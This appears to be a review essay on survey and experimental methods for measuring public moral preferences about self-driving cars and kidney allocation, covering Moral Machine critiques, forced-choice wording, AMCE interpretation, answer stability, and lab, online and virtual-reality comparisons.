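Almost all of this evidence comes from people who were paid. A volunteer on the Moral Machine site earns nothing by hurrying, pretending to be young, or returning under another name, so the main motive for false answers is missing. Bored volunteers can also leave, while paid participants must finish to collect the money. But volunteers have motives of their own, and no one has made comparable measurements of false answers on unpaid sites, so this reasoning is unconfirmed.

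Some people, like the "survey trolls" in the title of Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024), answer falsely for fun. A visitor might choose to run over every doctor to see how the results page looks, or to entertain a YouTube audience. Such people can distort the results more than careless ones. If a share *t* of visitors choose the opposite of what most people prefer, with equal strength, an effect shrinks to (1 − 2*t*) of its true size, so 5% of visitors doing this reduce it as much as 10% clicking at random. Their answers would also be most visible among the rarest choices, such as sparing a cat over a crowd of people, so a designer should be cautious about treating those choices as anyone's values.

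People can easily return to a site that has no accounts, but the Moral Machine's results held up when only each person's first complete session was counted. Enthusiasts and habitual pranksters therefore probably did not determine the main findings. Chatbots cannot have affected the published analysis, which appeared four years before ChatGPT.

A new volunteer site would find fraud harder to catch than a paid panel does, because anyone could enter and the site would lack verified identities and long account histories. Without payment, people would have little financial reason to send an AI agent to answer for them. But if people learn that the answers will decide how a car or a chatbot behaves, a company, a campaign group or a government would have a reason to submit thousands of answers without being paid.

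## Whether the question captures a value

Participants who are attentive, human and representative can still mislead a designer if the question doesn't offer the answer they would have given. Visitors to the Moral Machine had to choose which of two groups a self-driving car should save, so someone who thought the car should ignore age had no way to say so.

### Allowing people to choose equality

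In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) tested how much this omission mattered. They recruited about 3,000 people through Prolific to match the United States and the United Kingdom on age, gender and ethnicity, although older people remained slightly under-represented. They excluded 647 people who failed an attention check, leaving 2,352.

Bigman and Gray asked participants eight questions about how to program self-driving cars, each about a single feature. They randomly assigned 1,129 participants to a version with two options, such as killing elderly people to save children or killing children to save elderly people. The other 1,223 could also choose to treat the lives of children and elderly people equally.

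When people had only two options, they favored the same sides as Moral Machine participants, and 87.7% saved women rather than men. When they could also choose to treat both groups equally, 97.9% did so for gender and about 80% for age. Equality was the most common answer to every question except the one about saving more people or fewer.

Because people were randomly assigned to the two versions, the results can be combined. Only 2.1% favoured either sex when they could decline to, so at least 85.6% would save women if they had to choose but would prefer equality if it were an option. A forced choice can therefore produce nearly unanimous answers from a preference so slight that people drop it when they can choose equality.

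Bigman and Gray write that the two-option results closely match the Moral Machine's, but they match more in direction than in size. Saving women 87.7% of the time corresponds to an AMCE of 0.75, while the Moral Machine's AMCE for gender was below its 0.49 for age. In the Moral Machine, the groups always differed in some other way too, such as which stood in the car's path, and this could override a weak preference for women.

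People might have liked the third option only because it didn't mention killing. To check, Bigman and Gray asked 843 Americans on MTurk the same questions with a different third option, in which the car decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering the feature. Large majorities still chose it for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and social status (84.7%). The exception was lawfulness, where 53.1% preferred to spare people who were obeying the law.

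In a third study, 993 Americans chose which of two cars to allow on the road. One considered only the structure of the situation, such as how many people were in danger and whether the car would have to swerve. The other also considered personal features, including age, gender and status. Of the participants, 89.9% chose the first car. This is strong evidence against a car that uses all these personal features, but it is little evidence about age in particular. Someone who wanted cars to favour children but hated ranking people by status would also have had good reason to choose the first car.

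Bigman and Gray also ask what would have happened if the Moral Machine had made people choose between black and white pedestrians. The totals might have revealed a racial bias, but nobody would conclude that the public wants cars programmed with that bias.

### The Moral Machine team's reply

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, agree that the method can affect the results, but argue that Bigman and Gray's wording pushed people towards equality. The word "kill" appears in the first two options but not in the third. They say it would be just as accurate to describe the third option as a car that should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people".

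They point out that the wording of Bigman and Gray's second study lay between these extremes, and that on half of the questions the share choosing equality was 16 to 27 percentage points lower than in the first study. The wording may well be the reason, but the participants also changed, from a matched sample of Americans and Britons on Prolific to whichever Americans signed up on MTurk. Only random assignment to the two wordings could separate these explanations. A majority would probably still have chosen equality on age under the second wording, since a fall of 27 points from about 80% would leave 53%, but neither team tested the harsher wording.

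Awad and colleagues also argue that visitors to the Moral Machine could have expressed a belief in equality by ignoring age and deciding on the basis of another difference, since each dilemma involved at least one other. If millions of people had done this, the effect of age would have disappeared. The argument has some force. Someone who always saves the young favours them by 1, the maximum, so an average of 0.49 implies that at most 51% of the answers came from people who ignored age. But it doesn't follow that the rest wanted cars to take age into account. Bigman and Gray's results for gender show that people who would choose equality if it were an option will mostly pick a side when it isn't.

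The reply's main new evidence comes from an unpublished part of the Moral Machine. After 13 dilemmas, visitors could agree to help the researchers understand their decisions. Those who agreed saw nine sliders, one for each factor. The age slider had a baby at one end and an elderly person at the other, and visitors who valued both equally could put it in the middle. The reply reports the final slider positions for 585,531 people.

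| Feature | Choices in the Moral Machine | Most common answer when equality was an option | Most common slider position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | Larger group | Larger group | Towards the larger group |
| Age | Young | Equality (about 80%) | Towards the young |
| Crossing legally | Lawful | Equality in the first study, lawful in the second (53%) | Towards the lawful |
| Social status | High status | Equality (85% in the second study) | Middle |
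| Fitness | Fit | Equality (89% in the second study) | Middle |
| Gender | Women | Equality (98% and 93%) | Middle |

The slider settings confirmed the strong preferences for humans, larger groups, the young and people crossing legally, but not the preference for high-status characters. Visitors had favoured those characters in their choices, but most often set the slider to treat everyone equally. Awad and colleagues suggest that the choices revealed an implicit bias that people would be unhappy to see cars act on.

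The sliders are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because each one started at a rough estimate of the visitor's preference, based on the dilemmas they had just judged. A session included only two dilemmas designed to test age. If a visitor saved the young in both, the age slider would probably have started well towards the baby, and the visitor would have had to move it back to express a belief in equality. People often adjust too little from a starting point, and some visitors may have wanted to look consistent.

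Awad and colleagues note that more than 99% of these visitors moved at least one slider. But the number who moved each slider ranged from 581,496 to 190,862, so two thirds of people left the least popular one where the software had put it. The reply therefore also gives results for only the people who moved each slider, and the pattern is similar. This accounts for people who ignored a slider, but not for those who moved it too little. The sliders were also shown only to volunteers who had finished a session and wanted to answer more questions, which excluded anyone who had left in disgust at choosing between lives.

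The result for social status is more convincing than the others, because people had to move away from the starting point to produce it. The results for social status, gender and fitness all agree with Bigman and Gray's finding. The two teams' evidence conflicts mainly on age. Most people in Bigman and Gray's sample endorsed a rule that ignores age, as Germany's ethics commission did, while most visitors to the Moral Machine saved the young in particular cases. Bigman and Gray's question is closer to the problem a carmaker faces, because a carmaker has to write a rule, but researchers should also tell respondents what would be lost by following the rule.

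### Why an AMCE is not a majority view

Even when a question is well worded, the way researchers average the answers can mislead. An AMCE depends on how many people hold a preference and on how often that preference decides their choice. A minority with a strong preference can therefore outweigh a majority with a weak opposing one.

Suppose 100 people must each choose whether to save a young pedestrian or an old one in a series of dilemmas, where either pedestrian may be crossing on green or red. Sixty care most about the law and save whoever has the green light. If the signals are the same, they save the old pedestrian. The other 40 always save the young one.

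| Signals | The 60 save | The 40 save | Young pedestrian saved by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both green | Old | Young | 40% |
| Both red | Old | Young | 40% |
| Young on green, old on red | Young | Young | 100% |
| Young on red, old on green | Old | Young | 40% |

If each combination is equally common, people save the young pedestrian 55% of the time, and the AMCE of being young is 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10. A designer might report that the public favours the young, although 60% of people favour the old when nothing else differs. The more often the majority decides based on other features, the smaller the minority needed to make the AMCE positive. If the majority used age in only one dilemma out of ten, a minority of just over 9% would be enough.

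Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022), in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?*, criticise political scientists who read conjoint results as the preferences of a majority. They show that an average marginal component effect (AMCE) can have the opposite sign to the majority's preference, even if every respondent is rational. Imai (2020), in *Discussion: Conjoint Controversy*, reproduces their example of five voters. Three prefer a man to a woman of the same party but care more about party than gender. The other two care more about gender and prefer women. The AMCE of being male is −1/15, although most of the voters prefer men.

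*Using Conjoint Experiments to Analyze Election Outcomes* defends the AMCE as a meaningful way to combine individual preferences. In an election, it gives the average change in a candidate's vote share, which political scientists often want to know. Imai concludes that the two sides agree about what the AMCE measures and disagree only about when to use it.

The right quantity for machine design depends on who will use it. An engineer who wants to know how strongly age sways people's judgements can use the AMCE. A regulator who wants to claim that most citizens support a rule has to measure the share who support it by asking them directly. That share can also be misleading, as it was when 87.7% of people saved women.

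An AMCE sets a minimum for the share of people who have a preference, as the 0.49 for age does, but a small AMCE sets only a low minimum. The Moral Machine's AMCE of 0.06 for staying on course could come from 6% of visitors who never let the car swerve and 94% who didn't care. The published averages alone therefore don't show that a majority of visitors held any of the weaker preferences.

Some researchers now also report marginal means. A marginal mean is the average probability that people choose an option with a certain feature, such as the 55% for the young pedestrian above. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a conjoint experiment in which 14,239 respondents each compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI. It puts marginal means in the main text and AMCEs in a supplement. Marginal means are easier to read because they don't need a baseline, but they are averages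 of the same choices. Readers can therefore make the same mistake with them, by taking the 55% in the example as majority support for the young.

### Asking the same people again

Awad and colleagues suggest in their reply that people's preferences may also be fragmented and inconsistent because they have not yet settled. If so, the same person should sometimes answer the same question differently when asked again.

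In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested this by asking participants from Prolific which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants judged 60 pairs of patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of their features shuffled to make the pairs harder to recognise. Boerstler and colleagues defined stability as the percentage of a pair's repetitions in which a participant chose the patient they chose more often. The minimum is 50%, but someone choosing by coin toss would average about 59% over 20 repetitions.

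In the larger of the two studies, the patients differed in features such as years of life gained, time on the waiting list and number of elderly dependents. Each of the six pairs appeared twice per session. Almost everyone agreed on the three easy pairs, where stability was at least 99%. Stability was 86% to 88% on the three controversial pairs. Only 5 of the 52 people analysed gave the same answer every time to all six pairs. In the smaller study, which had 19 people and four features per patient, stability was 90% to 95% on the harder pairs.

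The average and spread of these scores imply that a person's second answer to a controversial pair would differ from the first about 17% to 20% of the time. Boerstler and colleagues cite a similar earlier result, in which 8% to 20% of participants changed their minds about sacrificing some people to save others.

Carelessness is unlikely to explain why people's answers varied. In the larger study, the software named the chosen patient and let people go back before the choice became final, which they did in fewer than 2% of cases. They also spent longer on answers that departed from their usual choice (for one pair, an average of 13.7 seconds, compared with 9.1). Boerstler and colleagues estimated each person's priorities from all their choices and found that answers were less stable when the two patients scored nearly equally on those priorities. The study can't show whether people found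 these decisions difficult or didn't mind which patient got the kidney.

Wavering is a fairly mild problem for a designer who wants a population average, because it mostly adds random error that a larger sample reduces. One controversial pair split 53% to 47%. If everyone had answered at random, stability would have been about 59% rather than 86%, so most of the split reflects disagreement between people who usually stick to their answer.

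Inconsistent answers matter more for a system that copies one person's judgement. Boerstler and colleagues trained a separate statistical model on each session and compared the models' choices for every possible pair of patients. In the larger study, models from two sessions of the same person agreed 80% of the time, while models of different people agreed 73% of the time. People may be more consistent than this suggests. Models trained on the choices of a simulated person with fixed rules agreed only 89% of the time, and the models of different people had an advantage because they were trained on all of each person's sessions.

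The samples were small and American, and they favored people who persisted. In the larger study, 82 people joined, but the analysis covered only the 52 who completed at least half of the task. Their decisions had no consequences for them, and doctors or kidney patients might change their answers more or less often. The evidence is enough to show that researchers should repeat some questions on another day, but not to predict how often people would change their minds about cars.

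### Perspective, time and the picture

People also answer differently depending on whose perspective they take and how long they have to think. *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* reports six online studies and a laboratory experiment on these effects. In the first study, participants chose whether a car should kill its only passenger or a single pedestrian. They imagined being the passenger, the pedestrian or an observer, and had five or thirty seconds to answer.

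Of the participants who had to answer quickly, 21.5% sacrificed the pedestrian, compared with 36.5% of those with more time. Imagining oneself as the passenger raised the figure from 22.8% to 32.4%, and among observers it was 30.7%. The comparison of fast and slow answers is weakened because the researchers removed a quarter of the participants after random assignment. They excluded people who had more time but answered within seven seconds, and people who had to answer quickly but took longer than that. The two groups may therefore have differed in temperament as well as in the time they had.

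The laboratory experiment avoided this. Of 218 people who completed an earlier questionnaire, 128 came to a laboratory in Denmark and each judged 84 dilemmas with varying numbers of passengers and pedestrians. The software accepted only answers given within the time limit and repeated any dilemma that a participant missed, so the researchers could include everyone. The table shows how often people sacrificed the pedestrians.

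| Imagined position | Five seconds to answer | Sixty seconds to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 32% | 43% |
| Observer | 39% | 50% |
| Passenger | 55% | 58% |

With a minute to think, people spared the pedestrians 57% of the time when they imagined being one of them and 42% of the time when they imagined being in the car. Whether they favoured pedestrians depended on the position they took. The Moral Machine didn't assign its visitors a position, and their preference for pedestrians was small, so it could easily reflect the position most of them imagined themselves in. In the online studies, observers answered much as passengers did, perhaps because most participants often travelled by car.

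It isn't obvious which of these answers a designer should use. Companies write software long before any accident, which is a reason to prefer considered answers to hurried ones. There is no equally good reason to prefer one perspective, since people will be passengers on some days and pedestrians on others. A researcher can randomly assign respondents to the three perspectives and report how far the results differ, rather than hoping that respondents will be neutral.

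Small details of a drawing can change the answer. In one of the online studies, some participants saw the passenger in the front seat and others saw the passenger in the back. The car drove itself in both pictures, and neither showed a steering wheel. Among people who imagined being the passenger, 18% sacrificed the pedestrian when the passenger sat in front, and 45% did when the passenger sat in the back. They may have held a person in the "driver's" seat partly responsible for what the car did.

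In another online study, people were less willing to sacrifice a pedestrian crossing at a red light than one on an ordinary crosswalk, contrary to what the researchers expected. They suspected that participants thought the red light was for the car. For the laboratory experiment, they redrew the scene with a green light for the car and red ones for the pedestrian, and crossing on red then multiplied the odds of being sacrificed by 3.6. The first drawing had apparently reversed the measured preference for people who obey the law. A larger sample would have narrowed the confidence interval without correcting this error.

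### Reasons that choices don't reveal

A conjoint experiment records people's choices, but a designer usually needs to predict their choices in situations the experiment didn't cover, which requires some idea of their reasons. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 Americans about who should receive a kidney. The participants discussed which features of a patient ought to matter, then explained their choices in three comparisons. Two of the comparisons came from Boerstler and colleagues' controversial pairs and again divided participants, 14 to 6 and 12 to 8.

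Researchers usually model such choices by giving each feature a weight, multiplying it by the patient's value on that feature, and adding up the results. The patient with the higher total gets the kidney. Researchers favour these linear models because they are easy to inspect, and some have used survey answers in this way to design algorithms for kidney exchange. Several participants described adding up points, and many said assigning weights came closest to what they were doing, although they couldn't give exact numbers.

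But ten of the 20 participants applied thresholds or otherwise treated a feature in a way that a fixed weight can't represent. For some, it mattered whether a patient had dependents but not how many. One participant reasoned that the suffering would be enormous whether one child lost a parent or two did. Others counted time on the waiting list only once it approached five years, because the interviewer had told them that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average.

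A linear model can misrepresent what someone values. Suppose a person thinks that having any dependents is worth as much as six extra years of life, however many there are. For patients with 0, 1, 2 or 3 dependents, the values are then 0, 6, 6 and 6 years. The best-fitting straight line through these rises by 1.8 years per dependent. If one patient has one dependent and would gain three more years of life than another patient with three dependents, the person choosing would pick the first. The model would rank the second higher, because it counts the two additional dependents as worth 3.6 years.

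The importance of one feature could also depend on another. Two participants said that dependents mattered only if they were young. Another gave more weight to waiting time when the patients were otherwise similar. Some people ignored small differences, and some based their decision on the feature they considered most important and looked at the next only if the patients were close on the first.

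People who agreed that a feature mattered often had different reasons. Some participants treated waiting time as a sign of medical urgency, others as a measure of suffering already endured, and others thought it was fair for people to take turns. These participants might make the same choice in a survey and then disagree about a patient who had waited for years but was still fairly healthy. Similarly, some people saw past drinking as a sign of whether the patient would look after the new kidney, while others held patients responsible for it. Evidence that a patient had stopped drinking should change the first group's answer more than the second's.

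Four of the 20 participants changed their opinions during the interview. One had said that a patient's ability to work shouldn't matter, then realised while comparing two patients that it might indicate quality of life. Six said they were unsure of their judgements, and some wanted more information before deciding. Keswani and colleagues argue that people partly construct their preferences as they deliberate, which would help explain why answers to the same pairs had been unstable before.

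Twenty interviews can show that these kinds of reasoning exist, but not how common they are. If half of 20 people use thresholds, the 95% confidence interval for the population runs from about 30% to 70%. Participants may also have made up their explanations after choosing intuitively, and some confused how they had decided with the policy they would recommend. Keswani and colleagues deliberately chose hard comparisons, so participants probably changed their minds more often than they would have with ordinary ones.

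The findings are stronger evidence against linear models than against conjoint experiments in general. With a large enough sample, a researcher can estimate separate effects for the first, second and third dependent, and test whether dependents matter more when they are young. But a larger sample can't show the effect of a feature the researcher didn't think to include, such as the dependents' age. A few interviews before the survey would be a cheap way to identify such features.

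### Faults that a laboratory would share

Moving participants into a laboratory wouldn't solve most of these problems, because they come from the question or the analysis. In Bergmann and colleagues' experiment in Germany, drivers had to choose between two lanes, just as visitors to the Moral Machine had to choose between two groups. The drivers couldn't ask for a car that ignores age. They also sat in the driver's seat and had four seconds to decide, less time than even the hurried participants had in the Danish experiment. So although they tended to spare children, they could still have supported the German rule against considering age.

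An AMCE calculated from laboratory data would be no closer to a majority view than one from a website. The effects of perspective and time pressure appeared in the Danish laboratory as well as online. People's answers would probably change between laboratory sessions too, but this would be harder to measure because participants would have to keep coming back. Even online, only 29 of the 82 people in Boerstler and colleagues' larger study answered every question in all ten sessions.

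Some of the faults are easier to notice in a laboratory. A researcher in the room can ask what a participant thought the red light meant, or enforce a time limit without discarding a quarter of the sample. But a designer can check the wording of a question without a laboratory or a huge sample. Randomly assigning about 310 people to two versions gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 16 percentage points, the smallest shift that Awad and colleagues attributed to wording.

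## What laboratory and simulator studies add

Laboratory studies usually cost more per participant than online ones. If people respond at home much as they do in a supervised room, the extra cost is worth paying mainly when a study needs equipment or consequences that a web page can't provide.

### The same task at home and in the laboratory

Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating variation in replicability*, tested 13 psychological effects by giving the same short session to 36 groups of participants, 27 in laboratories and nine online. Slightly more than half of the 6,344 participants took part online. Ten effects replicated clearly, one replicated weakly, and two did not replicate.

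Two of the successful replications concern how wording changes people's answers. In an American study published in 1941, 62% of respondents said the country should not allow speeches against democracy, but only 46% said it should forbid them. The other effect appears when people choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. They are more likely to choose the programme with a certain outcome if they read that it will save 200 people than if they read that 400 will die, although the two descriptions mean the same thing. Both effects recurred overall, so a designer can't expect a laboratory to remove the influence of wording.

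Klein and colleagues then tested whether each effect was larger in one country or setting than in another. Ten of the 32 tests were statistically significant, mostly for effects that were very large everywhere. Even in those tests, country or setting accounted for at most about 2% of the variation that other factors left unexplained. A larger follow-up, *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello, O'Donnell and others, 2018), also found very little difference between laboratory and online results.

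This is strong evidence for simple tasks, but Klein and colleagues had picked tasks that suited a web browser, and the laboratory participants used a browser too. They also compared the differences between experimental conditions, not the overall level of responses. People might admit to less prejudice when a researcher is nearby, for instance, and those differences could still be the same online and in the laboratory.

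Crump, McDonnell and Gureckis (2013), in *Evaluating Amazon's Mechanical Turk as a Tool for Experimental Behavioral Research*, chose more demanding tasks and compared MTurk workers with published laboratory results, without running a laboratory group themselves. In the Stroop task, people name the colour in which a word appears, and take longer when the word names a different colour. The delay was 293 milliseconds on MTurk and 214 milliseconds in the earlier laboratory study. They could also detect differences of about 15 milliseconds in how fast people noticed an object, because small timing errors on home computers averaged out.

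With very brief images, however, the MTurk results differed from those in the laboratory. In one task, an arrow flashes on the screen before a second arrow that participants must respond to. In the laboratory, a matching first arrow slowed responses if it lasted 48 milliseconds or less and sped them up if it lasted 64 or more. The MTurk workers showed no reliable effect until the flash lasted 80 milliseconds. A typical home screen refreshes only 60 times a second, so a flash meant to last 16 milliseconds can easily last twice as long. Such timing errors hardly matter for moral dilemmas, which stay on the screen for seconds.

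Complicated instructions are a more relevant difficulty. Crump and colleagues asked people to learn by trial and error which of eight shapes belonged to which of two categories. After 15 rounds, MTurk workers still got about 20% of trials wrong on the harder problems, while laboratory participants got fewer than 10% wrong on all but the hardest problem. Higher pay reduced dropout from about 25% to 11% but didn't improve learning.

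Some workers had apparently thought that the rule changed between rounds. Crump and colleagues therefore added questions about the instructions, which people had to answer correctly before they could start. The results moved closer to the laboratory's, although two of the four problems tested remained harder online. Crump and colleagues also changed the shapes, so the questions may not explain all of the improvement. They are still worth including because they take little effort to add, particularly when a study of values asks people to do more than pick one of two pictures.

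### Separating the setting from the people

A laboratory study of students and an online study of panel members differ in both setting and participants. Sauter, Stefani and Mack (2022), in *Equal Quality for Online and Lab Data*, partly separated these differences. In their first experiment, they recruited the laboratory and online groups from similar circles around a university in Munich. In the second, they compared 51 of the university's students in a laboratory with 43 German-speaking students recruited online through Prolific.

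Both experiments tested how much people slow down when they do two simple tasks at almost the same time. In the second experiment, shortening the gap between the tasks from 1,000 to 16 milliseconds delayed the second response by 510 milliseconds in the laboratory and 476 online. The effect therefore appeared in both settings, even though the participants came from different recruitment pools.

The data don't fully support the claim of "equal quality". A non-significant difference doesn't show that two groups are the same, so Sauter and colleagues also ran equivalence tests to check whether the data rule out any difference larger than a chosen margin. Only two of the nine tests showed equivalence, both in the second experiment. In one part of the first experiment, the laboratory group had 15 people and the online group had 112. Doing two tasks at once slowed the laboratory group by 229 milliseconds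 and the online group by 90. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −77 to 354 milliseconds, so the setting could have had no effect or a large one.

*Individual differences in online research* (McConnell, Hintz and Meyer, 2024) compared much larger groups, with 149 young Dutch speakers in a laboratory and 515 online. Participants completed 15 tests of language, memory and reasoning. Average scores were similar, with no clear statistical difference on any test. The biggest gap was in spelling, where the online group scored 0.63 and the laboratory group 0.59, perhaps because some online participants looked up answers at home. Some online participants misunderstood tasks that a researcher in the room could have explained.

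| Task | In a laboratory | Online | Online study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay in naming a mismatched colour | 214 ms | 293 ms | Crump and colleagues |
| Response to an arrow after a matching 16–48 ms flash | Slower | No reliable effect | Crump and colleagues |
| Delay to the second of two tasks | 510 ms | 476 ms | Sauter and colleagues |
| Spelling score | 0.59 | 0.63 | McConnell and colleagues |
| Nonverbal reasoning score | 0.60 | 0.57 | McConnell and colleagues |

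A person's score can differ between the laboratory and online even when the averages are similar. McConnell and colleagues cite a study that tested 127 people in both settings, a week apart. The average results were similar, but the correlation between a person's two scores ranged from 0.33 to 0.73, depending on the task. The week's gap may explain some of that inconsistency, since people's scores also vary between two visits to the same laboratory. As with the unstable answers about kidney patients, this inconsistency matters mainly for a system that copies one person.

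Ordinary moral dilemmas resemble the tasks that transfer well. They need few instructions and no precise timing, and they have no correct answer to look up, although participants can still ask a chatbot. But none of these replications included a dilemma about cars, so the argument relies on this resemblance.

### Virtual driving compared with text

*How does the method change what we measure?* (Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues, 2019) provides more direct evidence. Its first experiment had 85 participants with an average age of 23, mostly from the university in Osnabrück, Germany. Half wore a virtual-reality headset and had about four seconds for each decision, while the other half used an ordinary monitor and had no time limit. Everyone chose which of two people or animals to spare in 40 dilemmas, 20 set in a realistic road scene and 20 in which words replaced the figures on the road.

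In the second experiment, 93 people wore headsets and judged realistic and written dilemmas under two time limits. The longer limit was again about four seconds, and the shorter was 1.2 seconds for the realistic scenes and 1.6 seconds for the text.

Participants saved children in about 90% of cases and elderly people in about 10%, and the differences between methods were small compared with this gap. A designer asking whether students favour the young would have reached the same conclusion with plain text. The 90% also matches the figure from Bergmann and colleagues' virtual driving study.

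Sütfeld and colleagues conclude that the methods measure very similar things. Their evidence is convincing for the direction of the main preferences but less so for their exact strength. With only about 40 people in each group, the experiment couldn't rule out that the headset substantially changed how much age mattered. The headset group also had a time limit and the monitor group did not, so the effects of the headset and the time limit could have cancelled out. Because all the participants came from the same recruitment effort, the comparison doesn't show how students differ from website visitors.

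One difference did appear in the second experiment, where people gave elderly pedestrians more weight in the realistic scenes than in the text. Perhaps the word "elderly" made age seem more important by leaving out everything else about the person. But some participants said they needed longer to tell elderly figures from other adults, so the figures may have looked too young. Realistic pictures can introduce this kind of mistake, which a plain word would avoid.

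Earlier studies cited by Sütfeld and colleagues found large differences between responses to classic trolley problems in virtual reality and in text. In those problems, saving more lives usually means breaking a rule against killing. In Sütfeld and colleagues' dilemmas, the car hits someone whichever lane it takes, and the participant mainly compares the victims. The similarity between methods may therefore not extend to questions such as whether a car should swerve into a bystander to save five people.

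### What haste does to a preference

People showed a weaker preference for saving the young when they had less than two seconds to decide. This could mean that their first instinct was more egalitarian than their considered view, or only that they made more mistakes. If 20% of rushed answers were guesses, the rate of saving children would fall from 90% to 82% and the rate for elderly people would rise from 10% to 18%, without any change in values.

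Sütfeld and colleagues could rule out mistakes from running out of time, because these would have left the car in its lane more often, which didn't happen. They couldn't tell whether participants had misidentified the figures, pressed the wrong button, or failed to finish weighing the options. A short test in which people only identified the figures, at the same speed, would have helped to separate these explanations.

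Four seconds seems to be enough for a choice between two people. Participants with unlimited time still answered 72% of written dilemmas and 82% of realistic ones within the headset group's time limits. But in the Danish laboratory experiment on passengers and pedestrians, people's answers depended on whether they had five seconds or a minute. The time people need may depend on how conflicted they are, so researchers should test a time limit on the dilemma they plan to use.

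### How dangerous the choice looks

*Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers* (2019) combines a virtual-reality study with an online one. In the virtual-reality study, Kallioinen and colleagues showed 184 people two short animations of each dilemma, one for each action the car could take. Participants judged which action was more acceptable, without steering the car themselves, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Each person saw every dilemma from one viewpoint, as a passenger, a pedestrian in one of the two groups, or an observer, and with either a human driver or a self-driving car.

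| Choice | Action more people accepted | Estimated share | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A group with children or a larger group of adults | Endangering the adults | 71% | 50 |
| Pedestrians on the sidewalk or twice as many on the road | Endangering those on the sidewalk | 84% | 62 |
| Two occupants, by hitting a parked van, or two pedestrians | Endangering the occupants | 99% | 67 |
| Two occupants, by driving off a cliff, or two pedestrians | Endangering the occupants | 53% | 44 |

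The first row bears on how age trades off against numbers. The smaller version of this dilemma set a child and an adult against three adults, and the larger one set two children and an adult against five adults. Most people still protected the children. Age can therefore outweigh a modest difference in numbers, at least in this sample.

The last two rows show how people's assumptions about danger affect their answers. Kallioinen and colleagues intended the van and the cliff to have equivalent outcomes, with either the occupants or the pedestrians harmed. Participants evidently thought that people in a car would probably survive hitting a van. A designer who had tested only the van would have concluded that almost everyone wants cars to protect pedestrians, whereas one who had tested only the cliff would have seen an even split. A written question can state that the passengers will die, but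 in a realistic scene people have to judge the risk themselves, as they would on a road.

Real crashes rarely have certain outcomes, so a simulator could help researchers study how people trade off probabilities of injury. The researchers should also ask participants how likely they thought each person in the crash was to die. Otherwise they can't tell whether two participants disagree about values or about the strength of a car.

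The online study used simple five-second animations and had 368 participants from 24 countries. People judged human drivers and self-driving cars similarly overall, but they more strongly preferred that self-driving cars minimise harm. In the virtual-reality study, this comparison fell just short of significance in all three scenarios, which isn't surprising because only about 92 people judged each type of driver. The online study had twice as many people and more dilemmas per person, which probably helped it detect the difference more than a headset would have. Because the two studies used different scenarios, comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of virtual reality.

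### When a web page is not enough

Researchers can study some quick decisions online, because a browser can enforce a time limit and, as Crump and colleagues found, record responses precisely enough for most purposes. The advantage of a laboratory is that researchers know what else participants are doing. McConnell and colleagues cite an online study in which nearly a third of participants said they had been watching television.

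Physical action is harder to study online. Someone choosing a picture has time to consider what a good person would do, but a driver has to act quickly. *Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers* reviews an experiment by Luzuriaga and colleagues that compared people programming a self-driving car with people in a driving simulator. The programmers were more willing to endanger the car's occupants to save pedestrians. Carmakers face a similar choice, and the result suggests that cars that copied drivers would protect their occupants more than people want when they write the rules.

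However, some virtual-reality studies are poor tests of physical action. Pressing a button to change lanes is much like clicking on a picture. A steering wheel and pedals would be closer to real driving, but the results would then also depend on driving skill. A novice who hit a child by turning too sharply would appear to have chosen to hit the child.

In a laboratory, researchers can also record heart rate, sweating and eye movements. Eye tracking could show that a driver never looked at the second pedestrian, which would make the driver's choice weak evidence of how they value that person. A raised heart rate might reveal distress when someone answers calmly, but it would not show which option they thought was right, since people can be distressed by doing what they believe they should.

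Researchers need special equipment to study live interaction with a machine only if the machine itself requires it. A website is a natural place to observe how someone responds when a chatbot refuses a request, because people ordinarily use chatbots through a screen. But researchers need a simulator or a test track to learn whether passengers would grab the wheel from a self-driving car that brakes late. This behaviour matters to designers because a passenger who approves of a rule may still override it when frightened.

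### A choice that seems real

The participants in the driving simulators all knew that nobody would be hurt. *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets, 2018) used live mice to study decisions that seemed to have real consequences. A participant could let five mice receive an electric shock or press a button to send it to a single mouse in another cage. The shocks were fake, but participants did not know this.

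In the experiment, 208 participants first answered classic trolley problems about sacrificing one person to save several. Some then had to choose whether to let five real mice suffer or make a single mouse suffer instead, while others only imagined the same choice. People who imagined it were twice as likely to spare the single mouse and let the five suffer. Participants' earlier answers about human victims did not predict what they did with the real mice, but did predict how they felt and thought about the decision. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *People Make Different Moral Choices in Imagined Versus Real-Life Situations*, people who favoured outcome-based reasoning expressed less doubt and discomfort.

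These separate findings have different implications for a designer. The first compares an imagined choice with a real one about the same mice, so it concerns how many people make each choice. "Twice as likely" need not mean that the majority changed. In an invented example, if 30% of people refused to press the imaginary button and 15% refused to press the real one, most people would press it in both cases. A survey would then correctly show what most people do but overstate how many refuse.

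The second finding challenges surveys more, because it suggests that they can't predict how a given person would act. But failing to find a correlation in a small sample is weak evidence that none exists. Even if all 208 participants had faced the real mice, the experiment could have reliably detected only correlations of about 0.2 or more, and the actual group was smaller. The comparison also changed several things at once. Someone who refuses to kill one person to save five may be willing to shock one mouse to spare five others because they apply different moral standards to people and animals, rather than because they act differently from how they say they would.

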